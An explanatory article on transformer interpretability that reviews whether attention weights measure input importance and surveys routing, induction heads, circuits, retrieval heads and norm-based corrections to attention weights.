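# What attention weights can show besides importance: routing, mixing and information flow in transformers

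## What attention weights are, and why they fell out of favour as importance scores

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one position in a text takes from another at one step of the computation. The model computes these weights anyway, and they are easy to display over a text as a heatmap, so for some years researchers used them as importance scores, assuming that a word with a large weight mattered to the answer. Several experiments published in 2019 cast serious doubt on that assumption. They did not settle whether the weights are good evidence of other things, such as where a piece of information came from or which properties of two words the network had matched.

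### From tokens to weights

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table learned in training. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each of which adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum of the embedding and the layers' additions the residual stream. After the last layer, a model that writes text converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

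Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward network works on every position separately, while attention carries content between positions through several heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as reading from the residual streams of other positions and writing to the stream of the current one.

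The mechanism comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, and it resembles a lookup in which every entry matches to some degree. The reading position $i$ multiplies its vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix to form a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. Each position $j$ that it may read from supplies a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, and a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$. Query and key fix the attention weight:

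$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights, and the weights that each position assigns sum to 1. In models that generate text, the sum in the denominator runs over position $i$ and the positions before it. In encoders such as BERT, which take in a whole text at once, it runs over all positions. The full table of weights for one head on one input is called that head's attention pattern.

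If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 3 lowers the first weight to 0.24, although nothing about the first position or the reading position has changed. An attention weight therefore depends on the scores of all the positions, not just its own. The weights also always sum to 1, even if no position holds anything the head can use.

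The values enter only after the weights are in place. The head averages the values according to the weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Matrix multiplication is linear, so one can move $W_O$ inside the sum, a step that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) take in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$$

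The vector $f(x_j)$ is the projected value: what the head would add to the reading position if it gave source $j$ a weight of 1. The original transformer paper joined the results of all heads end to end and multiplied them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer, so the attention layer simply adds its heads' outputs to the stream:

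$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j)$$

These formulas leave out normalisation, bias terms and the encoding of word order. Recent papers such as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still use them with the same kind of omissions.

The rewritten sum already gives some reason for caution. Each weight multiplies a vector, $f(x_j)$, whose length varies. If that vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing, as Kobayashi and colleagues note. Beyond the first layer, $x_j$ is also no longer the embedding of token $j$, because earlier layers have added information from other tokens.

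### The dispute of 2019

People had practical reasons to read an attention weight as a measure of how much an input matters to the model's output. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk by a critic and a defender of attention, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recalled that they had both come to the question through medical text. Jain wanted to help curators find the relevant parts of clinical documents, and Wiegreffe was working on diagnosis codes for hospital notes. Someone who must check such a system's output wants to see the words that produced it.

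Such a user needs faithfulness, meaning agreement between an explanation and what drives the model's output. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader but may not be faithful. An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, since a wrong answer has causes too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

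Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights measure importance, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested a BiLSTM rather than a transformer. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a classifier turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news items, identifying diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

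To test the first expectation, they compared the attention weights with two other measures. The first was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word while the weights stay fixed. The second was leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37 on the IMDB film reviews, about 0.4 on a second sentiment dataset, and only around 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Leave-one-out gave similar figures, about 0.3 on IMDB.

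Jain and Wallace conceded that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words in the tail of a ranking can depress τ. But on all but one dataset, the two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with the attention weights, which noise alone would not explain. Stronger evidence came from replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, which raised the correlation on IMDB to 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the BiLSTM, which mixes traces of the whole text into each hidden vector, so a weight on that vector no longer applies to just one word.

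To test the second expectation, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the constructed ones on "was", but with either set the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The search often came close to the largest difference the distance measure allows. The positive cases in the diabetes task were an exception, probably because a few words there strongly indicate the diagnosis, so reducing their weight changes the prediction.

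In the same year, Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They used erasure, setting some weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and checking whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the most heavily weighted vector usually had more effect than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But in 84 to 90 percent of test cases for their main recurrent model, which typically attends over ten or fewer sentences, neither removal changed the decision.

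They then removed vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight beat a random order, but in many cases it did clearly worse than ranking by gradient. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many cases as the reverse. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the pattern Jain and Wallace found. Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance, and added that it "may yet be interpretable in other ways".

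Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the constructed weights. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so it would never produce weights that someone inserts by hand. The search for alternative weights also had too few constraints. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and their weights combine into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same number. Besides, the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

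They backed this up with four tests:

- They froze all weights to be equal. On two news datasets performance hardly moved (an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), which makes those datasets useless for the dispute. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much weights vary anyway. On one sentiment dataset they varied little; on the negative diabetes cases they varied a lot.
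- They handed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On IMDB it scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible. It succeeded: on IMDB it matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though less extreme ones than the text-by-text search had found. As a guide for the simpler network, however, weights from such a model scored only 0.700.

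The reply weakens the argument from constructed weights, but it does not establish that attention weights measure importance. Another network can benefit from the weights because they tend to fall on words that are informative about the label, which does not show that the original network's decision depended on those words. The imitation model is also ambiguous evidence, because it is a different network and its different weights might accurately reflect how it works. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of a decision. Looking back in 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and both rest mainly on experiments.

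### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of the last attention layer in recurrent classifiers with one or two such layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) similarly criticises the studies for dealing largely with encoders in classification and relying on sensitivity analysis. The classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested had one set of weights per prediction, whereas Jain and Wiegreffe count about 160,000 sets on a text of 100 tokens for a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads per layer.

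The difference in structure matters more. In the recurrent classifier, everything that reached the output had to pass through one weighted sum. In a transformer, each head's contribution is added to those of the other heads and to the residual stream, and later layers may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. A single weight would therefore probably predict the output even less well. But the first layer of a transformer attends over vectors that no encoder has mixed yet, so its weights might be better predictors than those in a BiLSTM.

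In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the first layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights, averaged over heads, was 0.69. It fell to 0.10 in the second layer and −0.11 in the third, and recovered only to 0.29 in the sixth. This is one small model on one task, and the correlations vary widely from sentence to sentence, but the drop after the first layer is clear.

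Work on large language models has made the verdict more specific. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence by removal: a passage influenced an answer if deleting it makes that answer substantially less probable. Plain averages of attention over all heads predict such effects well for some models and badly for others. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient and scored a source passage $s$ as

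$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They learned the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ by deleting random sets of passages from training examples and fitting the scores to the measured effects. The resulting scores are about as reliable as methods that run many deletions afresh for every new text. One of their examples shows why the coefficients help. Asked about a kicker's shortest field goal, the model Phi-3.5-mini listed distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to exactly those numbers in the match report, while two other heads gave theirs to seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

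So the weights do carry information about importance, but a person can't tell from a heatmap which heads carry it, and this method uses the deletions to find out. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that inspecting weights cannot establish a cause without an intervention. Weights also become better importance scores when they are corrected for what they multiply. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines each weight with the length and direction of the projected value. Removing the tokens this method ranked least important harmed the model's predictions less than removing those raw attention ranked least important, at every removal rate and on every model and dataset tested. Removal is an imperfect test, as Ferrando and colleagues note, because a text with pieces missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training. But it measures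 how much predictions depend on particular tokens, which is what importance scores are supposed to show, and raw weights do poorly on it.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) report in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* that attention-based methods are still the dominant way to explain transformers, often combined with gradients or other quantities. They too acknowledge that attention weights do not directly determine the output.

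### Three questions under one word

The debate over "explanation" had conflated three questions: which inputs the output depends on, where the content that a layer added at a given position came from, and why a head attended to one position rather than another. Answering the first requires changing an input and rerunning the model, because the answer involves every later layer. The second depends on the weighted sum, which combines attention weights and projected values, and the third depends on queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it carries over, because different matrices govern the two.

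The answers can differ for the same prediction. A sentence that opens with "the key to the cabinets", from the task Abnar and Zuidema used, needs a singular verb. Suppose an early head copies the information that the subject is singular from "key" to the position of "cabinets", and a later head copies it from there to the position the classifier uses for its prediction. The prediction depends on "key", since replacing it with "keys" changes the verb. But the later head took its content from the position of "cabinets", and it attended to that position because something in the vector there matched its query, perhaps a trace of the end of a noun phrase. Anyone who read the later head's heatmap as a list of important words would wrongly conclude that "cabinets" determined the prediction.

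When the input is redundant, a layer can also take content from a sentence that the decision doesn't depend on. Serrano and Smith mention a question about sports in which any one of several sentences is enough to identify the topic. Erasing one of them doesn't change the decision, even though the layer took part of its content from that sentence. The 2019 experiments are therefore evidence against using weights to answer the question about dependence, but they have little bearing on the questions about origin and matching.

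Four other readings of attention weights address those two questions. In the routing reading, a weight shows which position a head copies from. In the mixing reading, weights give each source's share of a layer's output, if one corrects them for what the head is summing. In the flow reading, weights combined across layers, for instance by Abnar and Zuidema's rollout and attention flow methods, trace how content travels from the input to the answer. The matching reading concerns why a head attended where it did, and treats an attention pattern as a record of which properties of two positions fit each other.

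## Weights as a record of where a head copies from

Elhage and colleagues expressed the routing interpretation mathematically by rewriting the formula for a head so that the attention pattern, which records where content came from, is separate from everything else the head does.

### Separating the source from the content

They write each position's vector as a column, so matrices stand to the left of what they multiply, and use $A$ for the attention pattern. $W_V$ and $W_O$ change what a vector contains but never move anything between positions. $A$ does the opposite: it mixes positions and treats every entry of the vectors alike. To make this visible, Elhage and colleagues use the tensor product, in which $B \otimes C$ means "mix the positions with $B$ and multiply each position's vector by $C$". With $\text{Id}$ for the identity, which changes nothing, computing the values (on the right),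 averaging them and multiplying by $W_O$ becomes

$$h(x) = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \text{Id})(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

The second equality holds because, when one such operation follows another, the position parts multiply together and so do the content parts.

A head's attention pattern is $A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$, leaving out the usual scaling. The query and key matrices affect the head only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices affect it only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what the head takes from a source and what it writes. The weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies the projected value $W_{OV}x_j$, which is the same for every reading position $i$. Two positions that give a source equal weight therefore receive the same vector from it.

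In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, one can follow this from the input tokens to the output scores. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that embeds tokens and $W_U$ the one that turns final vectors into scores. Then the whole model is

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right)$$

The term before the sum is a direct path from the current token alone to the prediction, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. Each head adds a term determined by two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$, scores how well a source token matches the token at the reading position. The OV circuit, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, lists how much the head raises or lowers each possible next token's logit if it puts all its weight on a particular source token.

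One-layer models make mistakes that follow from this separation. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It must then also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because the OV circuit depends on the source word "keep" and not on the current word, "in" or "at". Most heads in these models copy. A summary measure based on eigenvalues indicated that 10 of the 12 heads in one model tended to raise the score of whatever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues caution that this measure is strong evidence of copying but not proof.

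The separation also permits a thought experiment called freezing the attention patterns. One runs the model once, records every head's pattern, then runs the model again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has no feed-forward layers and we ignore normalisation, the attention softmax is the only nonlinear step, so freezing the patterns makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens. The scores then split exactly into contributions, each from one source token along one path through the heads. Freezing leaves out the tokens' influence on the patterns themselves, since replacing a word would normally change the attention weights too.

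### Heads that work on other heads' output

In a transformer with two or more layers, a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers. In Q-composition that output changes the later head's queries, and in K-composition it changes the keys, so both affect where the later head attends. In V-composition it changes the values, which affects what information the head moves.

The relay from "key" to "cabinets" and on to the verb, in the earlier example, was a case of V-composition. With frozen patterns, two heads in a row multiply out to

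$$(A^{h_2} \otimes W^{h_2}_{OV})(A^{h_1} \otimes W^{h_1}_{OV}) = (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV})$$

When a later head copies what an earlier head wrote, their combined effect has the form of a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its weights are the products of the two heads' weights, summed over intermediate positions. If the earlier head at "cabinets" gives "key" a weight of 0.8 and the later head gives "cabinets" a weight of 0.5, then "key" receives 0.4 through "cabinets". Two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

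Virtual heads are numerous because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. To test whether they mattered, Elhage and colleagues reran a two-layer model with its attention patterns frozen and removed all content that had passed through two heads. This had little effect on the model's predictions, although they suspect that virtual heads matter more in large models. They consider the pattern of a head that acts alone straightforward to read, but they expect a naive reading to mislead when heads compose. Their main example is the induction head.

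### An induction head on a repeated phrase

An induction head continues a sequence the way it continued before. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for which the likely next word is "sat":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "sat" gives most of its weight to "cat", the word before it, and adds a trace of "cat" to the residual stream at "sat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms its query from "cat".
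3. The head's key at "sat" contains the trace of "cat", so it matches the query and "sat" receives a large weight. This is K-composition.
4. The OV circuit copies "sat" and raises its score as the next token.

The weight in step 3 correctly identifies the position that supplied the predicted word. But the head attended there because it matched the trace of "cat" at that position, and the word "sat" had almost nothing to do with it. The previous-token head is even harder to understand from its pattern alone. Its weights show that it attends one word back, but not that another head uses its output to find where to attend.

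Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the definition testable. They showed models a sequence of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of ordinary language was no help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, which they call prefix matching, and must raise that token's score, which they call copying. They also tested the mechanism by changing the architecture. A one-layer transformer has no earlier head to shift information into the keys, so they let each head blend every key with the one before it:

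$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measure by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Ordinary one-layer models did not. And in small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning disappeared when they removed the induction heads.

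The same pattern can arise in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and that the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. After fixing a software bug in 2023, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in the original two-layer model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

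Later studies found induction heads in several kinds of transformer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small transformer on a task that requires only matching and copying. Previous-token heads formed in its lower layer and induction heads in its upper layer. Single-layer models failed at the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with an additional head built for copying had only 4 induction heads and copied better.

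There is also evidence that induction heads depend on their attention pattern to help models learn from examples in the prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), removing 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced this learning. Blocking only the links that make up the induction pattern reduced it about as much as removing the heads completely.

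It is less clear how much in-context learning these heads explain in large models. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained billion-parameter models with an objective that excluded every token an induction head could have predicted. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%. On 34 tasks whose answers the model must produce rather than copy, such as naming a country's capital, average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for an ordinary model. Induction heads are therefore a well-supported explanation of copying, but not of everything a model learns from its prompt.

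### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced routing through many heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. It used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit, its score before the final softmax, was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 over the subject.

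They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It reruns the model on a sentence but, only along one chosen path, replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If this shrinks the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", the path contributed to that gap.

Three heads near the top of the model, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, had the largest positive effect. At the last position they gave the indirect object an average weight of 0.59, and the more weight they gave a name, the more strongly their output favoured it, with a correlation above 0.81. In a separate test that did not use the attention pattern, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result into token scores. For all three heads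 the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The routing reading fits these heads very well because the weight shows which position they copy from, and they copy the name at that position.

Reading attention weights as a record of copying works less well one step earlier in the circuit. Path patching pointed to four heads that write into the name movers' queries and keep them from attending to "John". These S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend from the last position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues used sentences in which either the names or their positions had changed, and found that the heads mostly carry the position of the *first* "John", to which they don't directly attend. From a heatmap, one would instead guess that they copy the name. Duplicate-token heads and induction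 heads had already brought the position information to the second "John". Replacing these earlier heads' output with what they produce for sentences with different positions reduced the gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not the positions produced less than 8% of that reduction.

The full circuit contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all the heads outside it with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original gap. The circuit is still incomplete. Removing all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little of this copying did more of it. A search also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. A weight can therefore correctly show where a head copied from in one run without showing that the model needed that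 head.

The circuit carries over to somewhat different sentences. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), GPT-2 small reuses the same heads, with a few added connections, when a prompt repeats the indirect object. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some did not attend to either name.

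### Retrieval heads in long texts

Routing matters most where a model must find one sentence in a very long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads responsible with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides an unrelated sentence (the needle) in a long document and asks about it. They credit a head with copying a token when its largest weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model is generating that same token. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, then

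$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A score of 0.9 on a ten-token needle means that the head copied nine of the tokens. Each model went through about 600 tests, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

In every model, about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45 and 73 percent scored zero. Variants of a model, such as those fine-tuned for chat or longer texts, had nearly the same retrieval heads as the original. Their scores correlated above 0.8, while those of unrelated model families correlated below 0.1.

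Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads pushed every model's result on the needle test below 50, whereas masking random heads had a much smaller effect. With only some retrieval heads masked, models gave partial answers. When the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, one model recalled the sandwich but not the park. On a more realistic task, answering questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's F1 score by up to 23.1%. It also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to keep returning to the question, but hardly changed answers that the model gave directly from memory.

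Weights can also show when retrieval fails. When models made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input. That token is often an attention sink, a position that draws large weights even though heads use little of its content. Engineers already rely on the distinction between retrieval heads and heads that attend locally. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes systems that save memory by keeping the full text available only to retrieval heads, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) makes these heads a target for training.

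### The same source with a different effect

Wu and colleagues' score selects heads whose weights are easy to interpret, since it requires the attended token and the generated one to be identical. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score what a head writes. For a source position $j$ and a correct answer token $y$, the head's direct contribution is

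$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y^{T}\, W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $u_y$ is the row of $W_U$ that produces the score of $y$. They illustrate the difference with a question whose answer is "Yuki", although the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". One head gives those words a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favours "Yuki". Another gives them only 0.08 and contributes 1.3 to the score of "Yuki".

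On questions that share no wording with the needle, disabling the 50 heads that ranked highest by $\phi$ reduced Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 by Wu and colleagues' criterion reduced it only to 0.292. But much of that gap came from the copying requirement, not from the use of weights. When Gema and colleagues kept their own procedure but replaced $\phi$ with the attention weight, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the score to 0.148. The two versions did about equally well on two of the six models tested, and on Gemma-3-27B, disabling the heads chosen by weight did more damage. Attention weights can therefore often be used to find the right heads, but less reliably than a measure that includes the content.

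Even a head that copies may copy more than the token it attends to. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found "concept heads", which copy whole words by attending to a word's last fragment. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", ordinary induction heads attend to "window", while concept heads attend to "ane" and carry the meaning of the whole word. Disabling concept heads made the models worse at translating and naming synonyms. When 32 of the ordinary induction heads were disabled instead, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have copied verbatim.

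In copy suppression, a head lowers the score of the token it attends to, although its heatmap looks exactly like that of a copying head. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that attend to names as name movers do but lower the names' scores. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model favour repeating "love". The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

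McDougall and colleagues worked out what the head does from its weight matrices. In the OV circuit, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token put that same token among the ten whose scores fell most. In the QK circuit, when the query was the vector that predicts a token, the best-matching key was that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. They then deleted everything the head does except suppress attended tokens that the model was already predicting. This remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

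A head can also match words well but barely copy them. Olsson and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion parameters, has a head that matches words across English, French and German. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, probably because later layers must process its output first. Attention patterns are still useful for finding candidates. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) prefers prefix matching to copying scores for this, because nearly all heads have some ability to copy. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a probe based on the attention pattern alone worked worse than one that included the head's output.

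### With feed-forward layers

We can divide a transformer's output exactly among its input tokens only if the model has no feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so with them the output is no longer a linear function of the tokens, even when every attention pattern is frozen. The formula for a single head's output, $(A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$, still holds because it applies to whatever vectors $x$ enter that head's layer.

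Part of the chain can still be written down. In a one-layer model with frozen patterns, the input to each feed-forward neuron remains a linear function of the tokens:

$$a_{\text{pre}} = W_I \Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W^h_{OV}\Big) W_E$$

where $W_I$ is the matrix through which the neurons read the residual stream. One can therefore calculate how much each source contributed to a neuron's input, though not divide the neuron's output in the same way. McDougall and colleagues use another workaround. They pass each token's embedding through the first feed-forward layer and treat the result as the embedding in their QK and OV calculations. Predictions made this way held up reasonably well on real text: where the head's weight on a word was large, that word was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

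Other results show how much an account based only on attention can leave out. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the indirect object task when they knocked out any single feed-forward layer after the first, but failed when they knocked out all of them together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes the induction mechanism as more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers than in the two-layer case. *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing a model's strongest induction head with removing the feed-forward network in the same layer. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, in-context copying worsened by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the feed-forward network, which has no attention weights.

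## Weights as shares in a sum, corrected for what is summed

In the mixing reading, each term in a head's weighted sum, $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$, shows how much source $j$ contributed to the layer's output. The raw weights would give the correct shares if all the projected values $f(x_j)$ had the same length and direction. In trained models these values differ in both, so researchers have corrected the weights first for length and then for direction.

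Suppose a position gives three sources weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their projected values are $(-0.2, 0)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. The head's output is

$$0.7\,(-0.2,\,0) + 0.2\,(3,\,0) + 0.1\,(0,\,2) = (-0.14,\,0) + (0.6,\,0) + (0,\,0.2) = (0.46,\,0.2)$$

The first source has 70 percent of the weight but moves the output only 0.14 to the left, while the output as a whole points to the right.

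### Correcting for length

In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed scoring each source by the length, or norm, of the vector it adds:

$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

In the example, this gives 0.14, 0.60 and 0.20, so the first source drops from first place to last. For a layer with several heads, they add up a source's vectors over all heads before taking the length of the sum, so opposite contributions from two heads can cancel.

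They applied the score to BERT-base, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The lengths of the projected values varied by about 22 percent around their mean in an average head, and by far more in some heads. The correction mattered most for the separator token that BERT places after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that separators receive very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when no other token is useful to it, and called this a no-op, short for "no operation".

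The norms support that guess. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the weight on a separator and the length of its projected value was −0.69, so heads that attended more to separators tended to produce shorter vectors from them. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through the values rather than the weights, so a heatmap of the weights can't show it. The rarer a word, the longer its projected value tended to be (a correlation of 0.75), while its average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

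In a second test, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English, linked each English word to the German word with the highest score, and compared these links with alignments made by hand. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with raw weights and 25.0 percent with norms. The rate with norms was lower than that of one standard alignment program (28.4 percent) but higher than that of another (21.0 percent). Much of the error with raw weights came from the end-of-sentence token, which received large weights but had short value vectors.

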